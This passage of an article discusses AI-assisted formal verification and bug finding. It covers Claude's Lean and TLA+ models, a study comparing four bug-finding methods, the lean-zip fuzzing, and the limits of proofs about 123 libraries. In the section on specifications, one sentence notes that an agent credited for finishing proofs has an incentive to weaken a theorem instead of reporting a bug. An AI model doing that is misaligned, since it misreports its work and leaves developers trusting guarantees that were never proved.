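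Another developer had reported the defect ten days earlier. Runtime Verification withdrew its own patch, found a case that the other patch had missed, and took over a series of three patches. The series was under review on August 20.

No proof exposed this defect, and a no-crash proof about this piece of code alone would probably have missed it. The proof attempt did expose a mistake in a lemma the researchers had written. The lemma looked obviously true, but the AI prover Aleph found a counterexample in which a running total overflows. Valid input keeps the total within limits, so the researchers added those limits to the lemma and did not change the program. They then proved that the code always sets aside room for at least as many items as it later writes. Setting aside too little room had caused the 2024 vulnerability. The full proof was still unfinished in August.

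Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, found more bugs with much less effort. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Claude wrote models of the code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first. Tolmach and Klaus don't mention an ordinary review of the same code, so Claude might have found some of these bugs without formal models.

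Claude based its Lean models on its own reading of the source code and may have misread parts of it. Such mistakes matter much less for finding bugs than for proving that there are none. A developer can check whether a bug found in the Lean model is also in the real program, but a proof that the model is correct doesn't rule out a bug that Claude left out of the model.

### Four ways to find logic bugs

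Anthropic's December study tested how much reviewing alone can find. It compared four ways of using Claude Mythos 5 to find logic bugs. The researchers collected 21 bugs made public between 2016 and 2026: nine in the database SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in Brotli, another compression library.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that Claude received the faulty source code without the fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. The researchers counted a bug as found if an input made the faulty and repaired programs give different results. They tried each method three times on each bug, and one success was enough. Claude had only the code in half of the test, while in the other half the researchers also told it the invariant, the rule that the bug broke.

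| Method | How it works | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | The model argues that the code is correct and looks for steps it can't justify | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | A program works out which inputs would lead to a given point in the code | 0 | 2 |
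| Fuzzing | The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |

Code review and informal proofs, the simplest methods, did far better than the other two. The more elaborate tools may even have hindered Claude. In the symbolic execution test with the rule, Claude found 13 bugs while reading the code, but the tool confirmed only two of them.

The difference between 11 and 8 bugs is too small to rank the two best methods. Even if the 11 included all 8, the methods would differ on only three bugs, and if they were equally good, all three would favor the method with 11 by chance one time in eight.

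Knowing the rule made a much bigger difference, as it did with the parallel-execution bug in Monad. It was also a very strong hint, because the researchers knew which rule each bug broke. Somebody checking unfamiliar code has to work out which of many possible rules to test. Without the hint, even the best method missed 10 of the 21 bugs.

Models are quickly getting better at finding bugs through code review alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs this way, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. A current model might therefore find some of the Monad bugs that Opus 4.8 missed in June.

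The study suggests that once it is clear what to check, a model can often find the bug without a formal proof. The study did not include formal proofs, so it doesn't show that they would have done worse.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers found new bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security chip project Caliptra and Linux's eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* ("Linux, there are questions for your inspector"), reports more than a hundred violations in the verifier. One mistake can cause several violations, so there may be fewer than a hundred separate bugs.

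### Bugs outside the proofs of lean-zip

A finished proof can also miss bugs, as happened with lean-zip, the version of zlib verified in Lean. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged when "compressing" and "decompressing" it would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. A file from a stranger may contain something that lean-zip's compressor would never produce, so a separate proof is needed to show that opening it is safe.

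*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with Claude's help. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up early because it knew the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million test runs, and used several other tools to look for memory errors.

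None of this exposed a memory-safety error in lean-zip's own code. Claude, still unaware of the proofs, called it one of the most memory-safe programs it had analysed. Much of this safety comes from Lean itself, which prevents many memory errors in any program written in it.

Both bugs that turned up were in code the proofs didn't cover. One was the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which the proofs assumed to be correct. The other was in the code that opens archive files, and it let a malicious archive crash the program. Nobody had proved any theorems about that code.

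In 2011, researchers who tested the C compiler CompCert with randomly generated programs found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but did find some in its unverified front end.

### Whether the specification and the model are right

The bugs in lean-zip came from missing theorems and faulty supporting code, but a theorem can also be wrong for its purpose. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) compares proofs with tests to explain why this is hard to notice. If a test finds a bug, anybody can run the program on the same input and see the failure. A proof is a claim about every input, so nobody can check it by running the program. A mistake in the theorem's definitions or in the model of the machine can therefore make the result worthless without anyone noticing.

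Tolmach and Klaus give an example of a formal model that didn't match the program. Researchers asked Claude to describe in TLA+ how the database etcd uses Raft, a method for keeping several copies of data in agreement. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Such descriptions by leading AI models scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real program.

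The theorem can also differ from what people meant. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent that translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its translations, but only 60.5% had the right meaning. Giving an agent credit for finishing proofs also gives it an incentive to weaken a theorem instead of reporting a bug.

Keles thinks AI has made these problems more pressing. Readers used to assume that a verified system had a meaningful specification, because experts had staked their reputations on it and others had examined and reused their work. AI has perhaps increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is far too much for that kind of scrutiny. Keles wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and name the exact properties they have proved.

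Much of this can be answered for the 123 libraries because the no-crash property is narrow. The theorems are about the compiled programs, so Claude did not have to write its own description of each library. They also all state the same property, so a reviewer has to check its definition only once. Leip similarly argues that in x86 verification, the checker and the machine model are one-time work, and the statements about individual programs are much smaller than their proofs.

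It is also easier to agree that a library shouldn't read outside its memory than to agree on the right answer to a calculation, which can be a matter of convention. In Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues' *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, an agent built on Claude worked out what Python code was supposed to do and tested whether it did. It reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. Of 50 reports the researchers picked from the agent's 984, only 56% described real bugs.

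Keles agrees with this reply that proofs about compiled programs leave less to trust, and praises Anthropic and Theorem for stating the limits of their proofs. But the proofs still depend on models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a great deal to trust. Using one model for everything also means that a single mistake in it could affect all 239 theorems.

Leip's x86 theorem is short but needs careful reading. It covers the whole run of a program but allows a crash in the startup code, before the main function begins. It also assumes that certain memory requests to Linux always succeed. Both choices are reasonable for a first result, but a reader told only that the program was "proved safe" would not expect them.

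### Bugs that may remain in the 123 libraries

Logic bugs could remain anywhere in these libraries, including in code that Claude verified. For example, an image library could return the wrong colours without crashing.

Other bugs could appear when people compile the libraries for their own computers, because the C library may differ as well as the processor. Leip quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people use these libraries with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The verified programs contain musl, which is much simpler. For example, musl's function for comparing two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, while the glibc version that Leip had to verify has 316 x86 instructions. A proof about musl's function is no evidence that glibc's is correct.

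Compilers add a similar risk when source code breaks the rules of its language. Category Labs wrote a small C++ program with the same kind of mistake as its array bug. A loop replaced a number in memory with 0, but the function still returned the old value, 123. Without warning, the compiler had assumed that the loop could not reach that number, because the C++ standard forbids it. Such code can behave differently if it is built with a different compiler from the one used for the verified programs, or even with different options, as the Linux driver did.

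Threading is a gap in the proofs because many programs call a library from several threads at once. Threading bugs can be hard to reproduce. Monad's parallel-execution bug crashed only one computer on the test network, because triggering it required operations to happen in a particular order.

The 64 MB limit excludes only bugs that need a large amount of data to trigger. The proofs still cover a file that gives a huge width for a tiny image, because even a small file can contain very large numbers. Four bytes can hold any whole number up to about 4.3 billion. However, one of the known bugs took about 64 MB to trigger, so there may well be others just above the limit.

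Code that the verified entry points never reach is probably a larger gap. Claude verified about two entry points per library, while the OSS-Fuzz projects that Anthropic uses for testing have about seven each. If the 123 libraries are typical, Claude verified a little over a quarter of their entry points. The share may be higher, because Claude probably succeeded more often with small libraries, which tend to have fewer entry points. But even when every entry point has a proof, a library can contain functions that no entry point calls, like the archive code in lean-zip.

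An entry point also normally calls a few of a library's functions in a fixed order with fixed settings, while real programs may use other settings or call the functions in an order the library's developers never expected. Some of the libexpat flaws from June 2026 appear only when a program calls back into the parser at the wrong moment, so a proof about an entry point that never does this would not reveal them. Developers can cover more of these cases by writing new entry points. The no-crash property would stay the same, but each new entry point would need its own proof.
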